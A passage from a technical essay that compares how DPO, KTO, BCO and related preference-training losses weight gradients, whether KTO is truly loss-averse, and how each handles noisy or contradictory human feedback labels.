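| +20, 0 | 0.0119 | 0.0105, 0.0250 | 0.012, 0.050 |

For the pair at 0 and −60, DPO barely pushes either output, even though the good output is no more likely than when training began. This is because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two values, which is already wide. KTO and BCO still push the good output as hard as they did at the start.

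DPO pushes as hard on the pair at −40 and −60 as on the pair at +20 and 0, because both gaps are 20 nats. BCO pushes the good output at −40 about eight times as hard as the one at +20, whereas KTO pushes the one at −40 about a sixth as hard as the one at +20.

The baselines move during real training, which partly restores the coupling. If every pair in the data were at −40 and −60 nats, BCO's shift δ would settle at −5, halfway between the two rewards, and both outputs would have a weight of 0.027. The batch-average baseline of Jindal and colleagues would be −50 nats and would give both outputs a KTO weight of 0.020. Standard KTO can't adjust because its baseline is never negative, so its weights would stay as small as those in the table.

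When a pair separates evenly around the baseline, the unpaired losses keep pushing for longer than DPO. If the good output is at +30 nats and the bad one at −30, DPO's weight, which depends on the full 60-nat gap, falls to 0.0002. The KTO and BCO weights depend on each output's 30-nat distance from the baseline, so they are still 0.0045 and 0.0047. KTO starts with half of DPO's weight, but its weight is larger once an evenly separated pair is more than about 12 nats apart.

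The coupling comes from the loss, and paired data does not make it necessary. In a comparison by Higuchi and Suzuki, some losses depend on the difference between the good and bad log-ratios, while others add a separate term for each. SPPO, a method that learns from comparisons, belongs with the separate losses: in their simplified notation, it pulls the good log-ratio towards ½ and the bad one towards −½. (Their BCO entry has the wrong sign on δ in the term for bad outputs.)

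### Why independent weights do not make outputs independent

All outputs come from the same parameters, so pushing one of them also moves others. Write g and b for the gradients of log π for a good and a bad output, and w_g and w_b for the sizes of their weights. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two log-probabilities by about

good: η(w_g ‖g‖² − w_b g·b)

bad: η(w_g g·b − w_b ‖b‖²).

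The inner product g·b measures how much the gradients overlap. It tends to be large when two answers share much of their text. When it is large relative to the gradients' sizes, the two log-probabilities rise or fall together. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this effect gradient entanglement.

For example, let ‖g‖² = 1, ‖b‖² = 2 and g·b = 1.2. DPO's equal weights change the good output's log-probability by −0.2 and the bad one's by −0.8, in units of η times the weight. The good output becomes less likely, but the gap between the two still widens, so the DPO loss falls. If the weight on the bad output were 0.7 times the weight on the good one, the changes would be +0.16 and −0.20, so the good output would become more likely and the bad one less likely, as the developer wants.

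Unlike DPO, an unpaired loss can use such a ratio. But KTO and BCO do not measure the overlap, so they reach a useful ratio only by chance or tuning. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites KTO's separate constants for good and bad outputs as one way to adjust the balance. In their method for paired data, Afanasyev and Iov instead add 0.1 times the SFT loss on the good output, which gives that output a constant upward push regardless of the bad one.

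### A large log-ratio is not a high probability

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) analyses the gradients of DPO, KTO and several other losses in a common framework, to check whether each loss gives large weights to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It counts a pair as correctly ranked if the model gives the good output a higher probability than the bad one, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Most of the losses it studies can give too much weight to correctly ranked pairs and too little to wrongly ranked ones.

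Suppose that the reference model gives a bad output a log-probability 30 nats higher than the good one, and that DPO with β = 0.1 has closed 20 nats of this gap. The weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.012, but the model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the bad output. Deng and colleagues call this underfitting. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly by 30 nats also starts with a weight of 0.05, and they call this overfitting.

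The same problem affects KTO and BCO, whose weights also depend on log-ratios. Deng and colleagues' method, AMaPO, drops the reference model and adds a margin to the loss for pairs that need more correction, which increases those pairs' weights.

Whether this counts as underfitting depends on the goal. DPO's objective penalizes drift from the reference model, and its optimum need not rank every good output first. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 20 nats already corresponds to a predicted 88% preference for the good output. If people do prefer it 88% of the time, DPO has fitted the pair correctly, and closing the remaining 10 nats would overshoot the optimum. But the criticism is fair if a developer simply wants the model to stop writing the bad answer.

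### The first training step

With both λ constants at 1, KTO's weights start at a size of β/4, half the β/2 of BCO and DPO.

Averaging makes KTO's first gradient smaller still. DPO averages its loss over pairs, whereas KTO averages over single outputs. When a developer splits n pairs into 2n examples, each example counts half as much in KTO's average, which brings KTO's first gradient down to a quarter the size of DPO's on the same data. BCO adds the average loss over good outputs to the average over bad ones, so its first gradient equals DPO's.

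All three gradients point in the same direction, which is the average gradient of log π over good outputs minus the average over bad ones. DDRO with t = ½ and PMPO with α = ½ also share this direction. PMPO's KL penalty doesn't change it, because the penalty has no gradient while the trained model and the reference model agree. So on split pairs, these five objectives at first differ only in step length. Their different curves begin to matter once the log-ratios spread out. DRO takes the same direction only if V starts at ½ for every prompt, and SFT never does, because it ignores the bad outputs.

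Kruzhilov tested how DPO's gradient scales with β by training a 4-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

A smaller β therefore delays saturation, which lets the model move further, but it also makes every gradient smaller. With plain gradient descent, the smaller gradients can outweigh the delayed saturation. Of the four values in Kruzhilov's experiment, β = 0.002 moved the model furthest, to a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest value, 0.0005, the model stayed close to the reference model. KTO and BCO also have β as a factor in their gradients, so they should show the same pattern.

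The loss does not measure how far the model has moved, because it depends only on β times the gap. In another experiment by Kruzhilov, two DPO runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

### Does KTO need a higher learning rate?

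Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. KTO's smaller gradient seems to explain this. With plain gradient descent, a KTO learning rate four times DPO's would make their first steps equal, which is within the reported range.

However, they recommend that rate for AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels constant factors. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes each parameter by

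−η · m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the loss by c multiplies m by c and v by c², so the change becomes

−η · c m / (c √v + ε) = −η · m / (√v + ε/c).

The factor c now appears only next to ε, where it makes almost no difference unless c is extremely small. Kruzhilov estimated that at the start of one DPO run on UltraFeedback, β would have had to be as low as 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ to halve Adam's step. At the usual β of 0.1, a further factor of four has a negligible effect on the step.

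The settings that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend fit this account. Their six setups use β values from 0.05 to 0.5, so KTO's starting weight varies tenfold, but all use a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. In most of their experiments, they also ran KTO successfully at DPO's default learning rate. Those runs used RMSProp, which likewise divides the gradient by its recent size.

Their explanation is that log-ratios tend to be smaller in KTO. This describes how far the model moves, but not why it moves less. One possible cause is noise. The two gradients in a DPO pair come from the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the variation they share. A KTO batch can contain unrelated prompts, so more of that variation remains. Adam then takes steps of a normal size, but more of them cancel out. The bell-shaped weight could also contribute, since Adam does not restore the push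 on saturated examples when others have not saturated.

The higher learning rate for KTO therefore comes from tuning, and the size of the gradient weight does not justify it. The difference in rates still matters when comparing methods. Deng and colleagues tuned every method over the same four learning rates, from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. That range fits Hugging Face's advice for KTO, but its highest value is a fifth of the rate that KTO's developers recommend.

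## Are these objectives loss-averse?

By default, KTO gives each label a weight of 1, so a good and a bad output at the same distance from the baseline get pushes of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this default "loss-neutral". Summaries of KTO often say instead that a thumbs-down counts for more than a thumbs-up, because people feel losses more strongly than gains. Hugging Face describes the method as weighting examples "asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion", and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, expects a thumbs-down to produce the stronger gradient, though both sources list the default weights as 1.

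### A formal test

Economists measure loss aversion by comparing the slopes of the value function on either side of the reference point. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) uses an index that Köbberling and Wakker proposed in 2005, which divides the slope just below the reference point by the slope just above it. An index above 1 means loss aversion. For Tversky and Kahneman's function, the ratio of slopes at equal distances from the reference point is λ, with a median of 2.25.

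In KTO, the value of a good output is λ_D · σ(β(r − z0)). Its slope is λ_D · β/4 on both sides of the baseline z0, so the loss-aversion index, which is the ratio of the two slopes, is 1. Changing λ_D does not change the index, because λ_D multiplies both slopes and cancels. The ratio is also 1 at equal distances further from the baseline, because KTO's bell-shaped gradient weight is symmetric around it.

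DPO and BCO also have an index of 1, since their curves have no kink at the baseline, but further out the slopes on the two sides differ. In DPO with β = 0.1, a pair that the model has moved 20 nats in the wrong direction gets 7.4 times the gradient weight of one moved 20 nats in the right direction. BCO has the same ratio for single outputs 20 nats either side of its baseline. Both methods therefore weight failures more heavily than successes, which resembles loss aversion more closely than anything in KTO.

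*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes KTO's supposed loss aversion to "asymmetric saturation". The paper's own version for paired comparisons is asymmetric because it weights each comparison by the value of a sigmoid, which falls steadily as the model's chance of winning rises. But KTO's gradient depends on the sigmoid's slope, which is symmetric about its midpoint.

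KTO is not loss-averse because λ depends on the label rather than the sign of the gain. A loss-averse version would give a good output the larger constant only when its log-ratio was below the baseline, and a bad output the larger constant only when its log-ratio was above it. With β = 0.1 and a larger constant of 2.25, a good output's gradient weight would be 0.056 just below the baseline and 0.025 just above it. Every example starts training exactly at the baseline, where the weight jumps, so small errors in estimating the baseline could more than double an example's weight or cut it by more than half.

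### λ as a class weight

Ethayarajh and colleagues advise developers to choose the constants so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. (An early draft had an upper limit of 4/3, which Hugging Face still recommends.) Nowhere in this range do bad examples get more total weight than good ones. The early draft acknowledged that this suggests more sensitivity to gains than to losses, the reverse of the experiments with money. The best ratio also depends on the data. It was 4:3 on imbalanced samples from three feedback datasets, whichever label was rarer, but 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

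In one experiment, they started with equal numbers of good and bad examples and discarded 90% of the good ones, leaving one good example for every ten bad. They set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 13.33, which gives

(13.33 × 1) / (1 × 10) = 1.33,

or 4:3. With β = 0.1, each good output starts with a gradient weight of 0.333 and each bad one with 0.025, so ten bad outputs have a combined weight of 0.25. A thumbs-up now counts 13 times as much as a thumbs-down, although nobody's attitude to losses has changed.

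Claude's click log for October 2024 has the opposite imbalance, with 3.1 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. With λ_D = 1, the rule gives a λ_U between 2.1 and 3.1. This range happens to include the human median of 2.25, but it depends only on how many people clicked each button.

This is class weighting, a standard correction for data in which one label is rare. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which builds on KTO to train models that write code, describes the constants simply as weights on the two kinds of sample. Afanasyev and Iov present them as a way to correct for label imbalance.

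Repeating each good example 13.33 times on average would have nearly the same effect as setting λ_D to 13.33, except that it would also change the baseline, z0. KTO estimates z0 from all the outputs in a microbatch, weighted equally, so repeated examples would enter the estimate more often, while a larger λ_D leaves it unchanged. In the experiment above, about ten-elevenths of the outputs used to estimate the baseline were therefore bad.

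### How popular must an output be?

The constants also determine what happens when users disagree. Suppose many people rate the same output and a share p of them click thumbs-up. Adding up the gradient weights gives a net push proportional to

λ_D · p − λ_U · (1 − p),

so KTO makes the output more likely only if p is above λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U).

This threshold is 50% with the default constants and 69% with λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 2.25. In Claude's log, weighting the two labels to a 1:1 ratio would raise it to 75.7%, the average share of thumbs-up, so only outputs with above-average ratings would become more likely. The default constants would also make an output more likely if 60% of its raters liked it, even though that is below average for this log.

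A developer can set the threshold according to how much harm a bad answer does. If a bad answer does twice as much harm as a good answer does good, setting λ_U to twice λ_D promotes only answers that more than two-thirds of raters like. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting bad examples more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output. This choice reflects the developer's view of the harm and would make sense even if users had no loss aversion.

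### Trying a human-sized ratio

Ethayarajh and colleagues varied λ_D from 0.5 to 2 while training Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The data had equal numbers of good and bad examples.

| λ_D | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 47 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | 50.6 | 52 |
| 1 (default) | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| between 1 and 2 | 45.4 | 52 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 43 |

At λ_D = 0.5, a bad example counts twice as much as a good one, which is close to the median for human loss aversion. With this setting, the model scored 22 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard than with the default, and well below its score of 46.3 before KTO. On GSM8K, however, the worst setting was λ_D = 2, which gives good examples more weight. Equal weights did best on both tests.

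These tests measure reasoning, not how users would feel about the models, but they suggest that copying the human ratio into the loss is a poor default. Other published settings favour good examples. A variant of KTO without a reference model used λ_D = 1.75, and Liu and colleagues used 1.1 for KTO in *Humanline*.

### Asymmetries that do not come from λ

KTO has another asymmetry because its baseline can't fall below zero. When training goes well, good outputs have positive log-ratios and bad ones negative, so a positive baseline is closer to the good outputs. With β = 0.1 and a baseline of 10 nats, a good output at +20 has a gradient weight of 0.0197, while a bad output at −20 has one of −0.0045, less than a quarter of the size. A baseline of −10 would reverse the two sizes, but KTO replaces negative estimates with zero. Bad outputs therefore tend to saturate sooner, as the early draft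 of the KTO paper also noted. This favours learning from thumbs-up, the opposite of what the summaries claim. A bad output that the model has made more likely is an exception, because it can be close to a positive baseline and so have a large gradient weight.

PMPO's weight α sets how the push is divided between good and bad outputs, and the recommended starting value of ½ weights them equally. Setting α to 0.31 would push bad outputs 2.25 times as hard as good ones, which matches the human loss-aversion ratio, but it would also require a stronger KL penalty to keep the probability of a consistently disliked output from falling to zero. When half of the outputs to a prompt are bad, the required penalty weight rises from 1 to about 1.4.

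BCO has no such setting, but it averages over good and bad outputs separately, which balances the labels automatically. In Claude's log, each thumbs-down would count about 3.1 times as much as each thumbs-up at the start of training, only because there are fewer thumbs-downs.

In DRO, a thumbs-down initially gets more gradient weight than a thumbs-up on easy prompts and less on hard ones.

DDRO's asymmetry depends on how far an output's probability has moved. Both versions of the loss push a bad output down harder the more likely it has become, which resembles loss aversion. But the smoothed version also pushes a good output up less when its probability has fallen than when it has risen, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

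### Humanline and the distortion of probability

Humanline restores the weighting function, the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. Liu and colleagues argue that people's distortion of probabilities helps explain why models learn better from their own fresh samples than from a fixed dataset. Their weighting function comes from Tversky and Kahneman:

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here a is the probability of a result at least as good as the one being weighted. When γ = 1, probabilities are not distorted. The median estimate of γ for gains in 1992 was 0.61. Using that estimate, suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 20% and $50 with probability 60%. Since Ω(0.2) = 0.26, people overweight the extreme prize of $100, giving it a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.2. The chance of winning at least $50 is 80%, and Ω(0.8) = 0.61, so the moderate prize of $50 gets a weight of 0.61 −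 0.26 = 0.35, which is less than its probability of 0.6.

Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way, with log-ratios in place of dollars. Ideally, then, a model would train on outputs in the proportions that people perceive. Fresh samples come closer to those proportions than old data from a much better or worse model. To imitate the distortion on any dataset, they derive a filter:

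1. Any particular long text has a tiny probability p. Assuming that texts with more extreme log-ratios have negligible total probability, the perceived probability is about p^γ.
2. This is a product of one factor for each token, so the filter can treat tokens separately.
3. The filter rejects a token if the ratio π/π_ref falls below a random threshold. The constant γ determines the distribution of the threshold.
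4. A more general filter has random limits on both sides. As their randomness shrinks to zero, the limits become fixed, which gives the range that PPO uses for clipping.

Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipping, which its inventors introduced to stabilise training, already reflects human perception to some extent.

However, the filter fails a simple check at the start of training, when the two models are identical. Every token then has a ratio of 1 and the same chance of rejection, so the accepted tokens follow the model's own probabilities, undistorted, for any γ. The error seems to come from the proof, which compares π^γ with π_ref^γ even though the samples come from π_ref.

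The connection with PPO is also weak. In the model of human perception, the random threshold follows a Beta(γ, 1) distribution, with γ at most 1. To obtain PPO's fixed clipping limits, the proof lets both parameters of the distribution grow to infinity, so the result no longer depends on the human value of γ. Any fixed threshold is the limit of increasingly predictable random ones, so the theorem doesn't show that PPO's clipping range matches how people perceive probability.

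### What Humanline does in practice

The practical method copies the current model into the reference model after computing the loss but before updating the current model, so the reference model stays one update behind. It also clips each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before using it in the loss. Liu and colleagues chose these limits by tuning, and moderate changes to them made little difference.

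They applied the method to KTO, DPO and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares the rewards of several outputs to one prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a version of UltraFeedback, using 10,000 pairs for DPO and 20,000 single outputs for the other two. For the runs with fresh data, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best and worst. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length:

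| Objective | Fixed data | Fixed data with Humanline | Fresh samples | Fresh samples with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

Humanline closes nearly the whole gap between fixed and fresh data on this measure, but for KTO that result depends on the adjustment for length. Without the adjustment, Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for fresh samples, whose answers were longer. The pattern was similar for DPO on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Humanline slightly beat fresh samples on the adjusted measure, but its unadjusted win rate was 61.4%, compared with 74.2% for fresh samples. In the DPO runs, the quarter of the data that was least likely under the reference model also gave significantly worse results than the rest.

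Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. Sampling new answers every 64 steps instead of every step made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but with Humanline the model reached 59.3% on the MATH500 test, the same as with sampling every step. On the instruction-following task, Humanline on fixed data took less than a sixth of the time GRPO needed with fresh samples.

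These gains are useful, but explaining them doesn't require human perception. A program checked the mathematics answers, so no person's sense of probability affected the labels. Liu and colleagues reply that the reasoning is still in language, a human abstraction. A simpler explanation is that a recent reference model and a limit on extreme tokens stop old data from moving the model too far. The best update schedule also varied by task, which prospect theory doesn't predict. Updating the reference model at every step worked for following instructions but made training collapse in mathematics, where updating every 12 to 24 steps worked.

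Frequent updates also weaken diminishing sensitivity, the part of prospect theory that KTO does use. They keep log-ratios close to zero, where the logistic curve is almost straight. At β = 0.25, the value in these experiments, an output 2 nats from the baseline still has 94% of the maximum gradient weight.

*AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, a Chicago Booth article about the research, describes the link to prospect theory as only one possible explanation for the results. In the article, Ethayarajh notes that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a combination of online training and Humanline.

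### Evidence from people

The best experimental support for KTO's behavioural origins concerns features other than loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed parts of the value function one at a time and averaged the results over six tests. Standard KTO scored 39.9. The average fell to 38.1 with the baseline fixed at zero, to 36.4 with a logarithmic curve instead of the S-shaped one, and to 29.7 with a straight line. A reference point and diminishing sensitivity therefore seem to help. But engineers also use losses that flatten at both ends to limit the influence of outliers, so these results don't show that KTO works because it resembles human psychology.

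Against the same reference answers, KTO's win rate was 10.8 percentage points higher than DPO's with human judges and 5.2 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the difference may be larger with human judges because KTO aims to maximize the value of an output instead of the likelihood of a preference. However, the judges only chose the better of two texts, so their choices don't show whether they would feel a decline in quality more strongly than an equal improvement.

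Researchers cannot answer that question from thumbs data either. As *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) explains, they can estimate λ only from gambles that set a possible gain against a possible loss, and a user who rates a finished answer is not making such a choice. A direct test could ask people to choose between a model that always gives answers of the usual quality and one that is equally likely to give a better or a worse answer. Neither the study by Ethayarajh and colleagues nor the one by Liu and colleagues includes such a test, and Liu and colleagues consider it intractable to measure people's biases over the huge range of texts a model can produce.

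The psychophysics study offered gambles to language models and estimated that their λ was close to 1, for example 1.08 for Grok 4.3, while the typical human value is about 2. The study did not examine which training losses had produced the models' choices.

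## What do the objectives do with hard, mislabelled and contradictory examples?

People click the wrong button, and they disagree with one another. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's public dialogue dataset is inconsistent. When a model gets an example badly wrong, the label may be a mistake, or the model may have more to learn. The log-ratio looks the same in both cases, so the form of each loss determines how it treats such examples.

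### KTO gives up on extreme examples

Proposition 4.1 of the KTO paper shows that an example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as its log-ratio moves infinitely far from the baseline in either direction, provided that the gradient of log π(y|x) stays bounded. This follows from the bell-shaped weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. If the "good" label was a mistake, KTO avoids fitting noise. If the output is a correct answer to a hard problem, KTO may never learn it, and the model underfits. To reduce underfitting, they suggest a lower β and more epochs (passes over the data). Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 triples the weight of an output 40 nats from the baseline, from 0.0018 to 0.0052. But it does the same for a mislabelled output, so lowering β also weakens the protection against noise.

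Every example starts training with a log-ratio of zero, where KTO's push is strongest, even if its output is very unlikely under the reference model. An example becomes "hard" in the sense used here only when other, similar examples move its log-ratio far in the direction opposite to its label. A mislabelled example therefore gets a full push at first, and the push becomes negligible only once the example has become hard. If no other example resembles it, the model learns the mistake.

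On UltraFeedback, training with the default β of 0.1 showed little sign of underfitting. Lowering β to 0.01 changed accuracy from 53.5 to 54.0 on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 49.8 on BIG-Bench Hard. Raising it to 0.5 cut GSM8K accuracy to 45.0, a drop consistent with underfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise developers with paired data to use DPO if the data has little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise. They base this advice on their theory, as their experiments did not vary the amount of noise.

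Statisticians call a loss "redescending" if an outlier's influence falls back to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four of its variants lack this property. When a flipped label completely contradicts the model, DPO's weight on that example approaches its maximum, β. The proof covers only these five paired losses, so it doesn't establish their broader conclusion that no existing alignment method is redescending. KTO's weight does fall back to zero.

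Hölder-DPO is close to KTO in how it weights examples. If g is β times the gap between the two log-ratios in a pair, DPO's weight is proportional to σ(−g), and Hölder-DPO multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by σ(g)^γ. At γ = 1 the product is σ(g)σ(−g), which is KTO's bell curve applied to a pair. Identifying the flipped labels requires the assumption that a model trained on clean data would give them almost no probability. That is reasonable for blatant errors, but when people split 60–40 between two answers, the flipped label still has a probability of 40%.

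### Symmetric losses and random flips

A second argument for KTO's robustness concerns the loss itself. A loss is symmetric if an example's loss under one label and its loss under the other always add up to the same constant K:

ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) = K

With both λ constants at 1, KTO's loss is 1 − σ(u) for a good output and σ(u) for a bad one, so the two losses add up to K = 1 at every u. The log-loss in BCO and DPO is not symmetric, because its two values add up to 1.39 at u = 0 and to 4.04 at u = 4.

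Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, showed that counting classification errors tolerates noisy labels, and that squared error tolerates only uniform noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, extended the result to all symmetric losses. Their proof is short. If each label flips with probability η, the expected loss of an example is

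(1 − η) · ℓ + η · (K − ℓ) = (1 − 2η) · ℓ + ηK,

where ℓ is its loss under the correct label. The noise multiplies the clean loss by a constant and adds another constant. As long as η is below ½, the classifier that minimises the clean loss therefore also minimises the noisy one.

At every step of training, KTO's pushes for the two labels are equal and opposite at a given log-ratio and baseline, so flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the average push by 1 − 2η. With 20% of labels flipped, each output gets 60% of its clean push, in the right direction. Under BCO, a good output's average push becomes β(1 − η − σ(u)). With the same flips, this reaches zero at σ(u) = 0.8, so BCO stops raising the output's log-ratio about 14 nats above the baseline when β = 0.1. In DRO, which uses squared error, the flips shrink the gap between the target log-ratios of good and bad outputs to 60% of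 its clean size.

BCO still stops on the correct side of the baseline. If a model could fit every output separately, log-loss would also classify them all correctly despite the flipped labels. Log-loss is weaker when examples share parameters, because its gradient is largest on the examples that the model gets most wrong, and many of those have flipped labels.

### When the noise is not uniform

Thumbs data rarely satisfies the uniform-noise condition. In Meta's dataset, for instance, a "bad" label often meant only that a satisfied user had not reacted. If the error rates differ between good and bad outputs but are known, Ghosh and colleagues show that a weight on one label restores the guarantee. Suppose 40% of good outputs carry a "bad" label and 5% of bad outputs carry a "good" one. The loss on every "bad" label then needs a weight of

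(1 − 0.40 + 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 + 0.40) = 0.48.

In KTO this means setting λ_U to 0.48 and λ_D to 1. The model then promotes any output with more than 32.5% thumbs-up, which is halfway between the 60% a good output receives and the 5% a bad one does. With the default constants, the threshold would be 50%.

Paired feedback avoids the problem of unequal error rates. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that swapping the two outputs in a pair also swaps the label, so the unequal rates average out to a single uniform rate. Unpaired feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a single output, has no second output to swap, so its error rates can stay unequal.

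Label noise can also depend on the example. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates uniform flips from flips that become more likely as two answers get closer in quality. It gives the second kind a flip probability of 1 − σ(α · ΔR), where ΔR is the difference in reward and a smaller α means noisier labels. At α = 1, this equals the rate of disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so DPO already allows for it.

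A symmetric loss tolerates noise of this kind only under further conditions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that KTO's type of loss does so if some classifier could get every clean label right and β is large enough. A large β makes the loss resemble a simple count of errors. The KTO paper, by contrast, advises lowering β when the model underfits. If the best achievable clean loss is ε instead of zero, a classifier trained on noisy labels with a symmetric loss has a clean loss of at most ε/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest flip rate of any example. If η_max is 40%, this bound is 5ε.

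Zhu and colleagues observe that a rejected answer may contain correct reasoning steps and a preferred one may contain errors, yet most losses treat all tokens in an answer alike. KTO and BCO do too. PORT gives less weight to suspect tokens, but it finds them by comparing the two answers position by position, so it needs paired data.

### Experiments with noisy labels

Nishimori and colleagues replaced DPO's log-loss with symmetric losses, including the sigmoid loss that KTO uses. In a first test on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, the model had to learn which digit was larger. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with log-loss.

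They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and flipped a known share of the labels. The table gives win rates in percent against reference answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sigmoid | Anthropic, DPO | Anthropic, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3 | 63.3 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
| 20% | 58.3 | 63.5 | 81.8 | 84.4 |
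| 30% | 57.0 | 62.8 | 81.5 | 83.9 |
| 40% | 55.5 | 60.7 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

Performance with the sigmoid loss falls less as label noise grows, as the theory predicts. But more than half of its lead at 40% noise is already present with no added flips. This may be because the original labels contain errors, or the sigmoid curve may help for some other reason. A DPO variant designed for noisy labels did no better than DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate.

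Their guarantee assumes unlimited data and noise that does not depend on the example, and they did not test unpaired training. Ma and colleagues offer some evidence on unpaired training. The "bad" examples for their one-user models were other people's texts, many of which had qualities the target user would also want. In all five tasks, both KTO and BCO scored below ordinary SFT on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's real text. On review writing, for example, SFT scored 0.319, BCO 0.315 and KTO 0.298.

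Their fix treats the other users' texts as a mixture in which a share α is really good. It estimates the loss on the truly bad part by subtraction:

(loss of other users' texts as bad − α · loss of the target user's texts as bad) / (1 − α)

With this correction to BCO, and separate moving averages for its baseline, the review score rose to 0.353. For a symmetric loss, where ℓ(−u) = 1 − ℓ(u), the subtraction only multiplies the whole loss by 1/(1 − α) and adds a constant. KTO on balanced data should therefore have been immune to this contamination, a realistic case of one-sided noise, yet it did worse than BCO on every task. One possible reason is the learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what KTO's developers recommend.

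### When people disagree about the same two answers

Noise theory assumes that each example has a correct label. Theorem 4.3 of the KTO paper deals with open disagreement. For one prompt, a share p of people prefer answer a to answer b, and the rest prefer b. With u = β(r_a − r_b), the DPO loss is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u).

Its derivative is σ(u) − p, so the minimum is at σ(u) = p. Solving for the model's probabilities gives

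π(a)/π(b) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(a)/π_ref(b).

If p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write b as a, the trained model still prefers b, the minority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a worst case, but a factor of 58 is only about 4 nats, and the log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by more. DPO is also behaving as designed, since it has learned that a has the higher reward, but a 60–40 split implies too small a difference in reward to justify a large move from the reference model.

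For KTO, splitting the pairs makes a good in a share p of its examples and bad in the rest, and the reverse for b. With both λ constants at 1, the net gradient weights are

a: +(2p − 1) · β · σ(u_a)(1 − σ(u_a))

b: −(2p − 1) · β · σ(u_b)(1 − σ(u_b)),

where u_a and u_b are the usual KTO quantities for the two answers. Whenever p is above ½, a gets an upward push and b a downward push, wherever the model is. If a and b are the only possible answers, every small KTO step therefore raises the odds of a, as the theorem states.

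The pushes never balance, so KTO has no optimum at finite odds. It keeps moving the model towards a until the weights saturate or training ends, and saturation comes far too late to preserve b. With β = 0.1 and a baseline of zero, the push on b halves only after b has become about 45 million times less likely.

The other losses in the table settle at finite odds. The table shows the final probability of a when 60% of people prefer it, for a prompt with only these two answers and equal numbers of examples of each. The settings are β = 0.1 for DPO, BCO and KTO, τ = 1 for DRO, and α = ½ with a penalty weight of 1 for PMPO.

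| Objective | Reference model gives a 50% | Reference model gives a 1% |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on good outputs | 60% | 60% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 36.8% |
| BCO | 99.97% | 97.1% |
| KTO | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| DRO | 55% | 1.2% |
| PMPO | 60% | 11% |

BCO uses log-loss, but it fits each answer to its own share of thumbs-up. This doubles the gap in log-ratios, which multiplies the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300.

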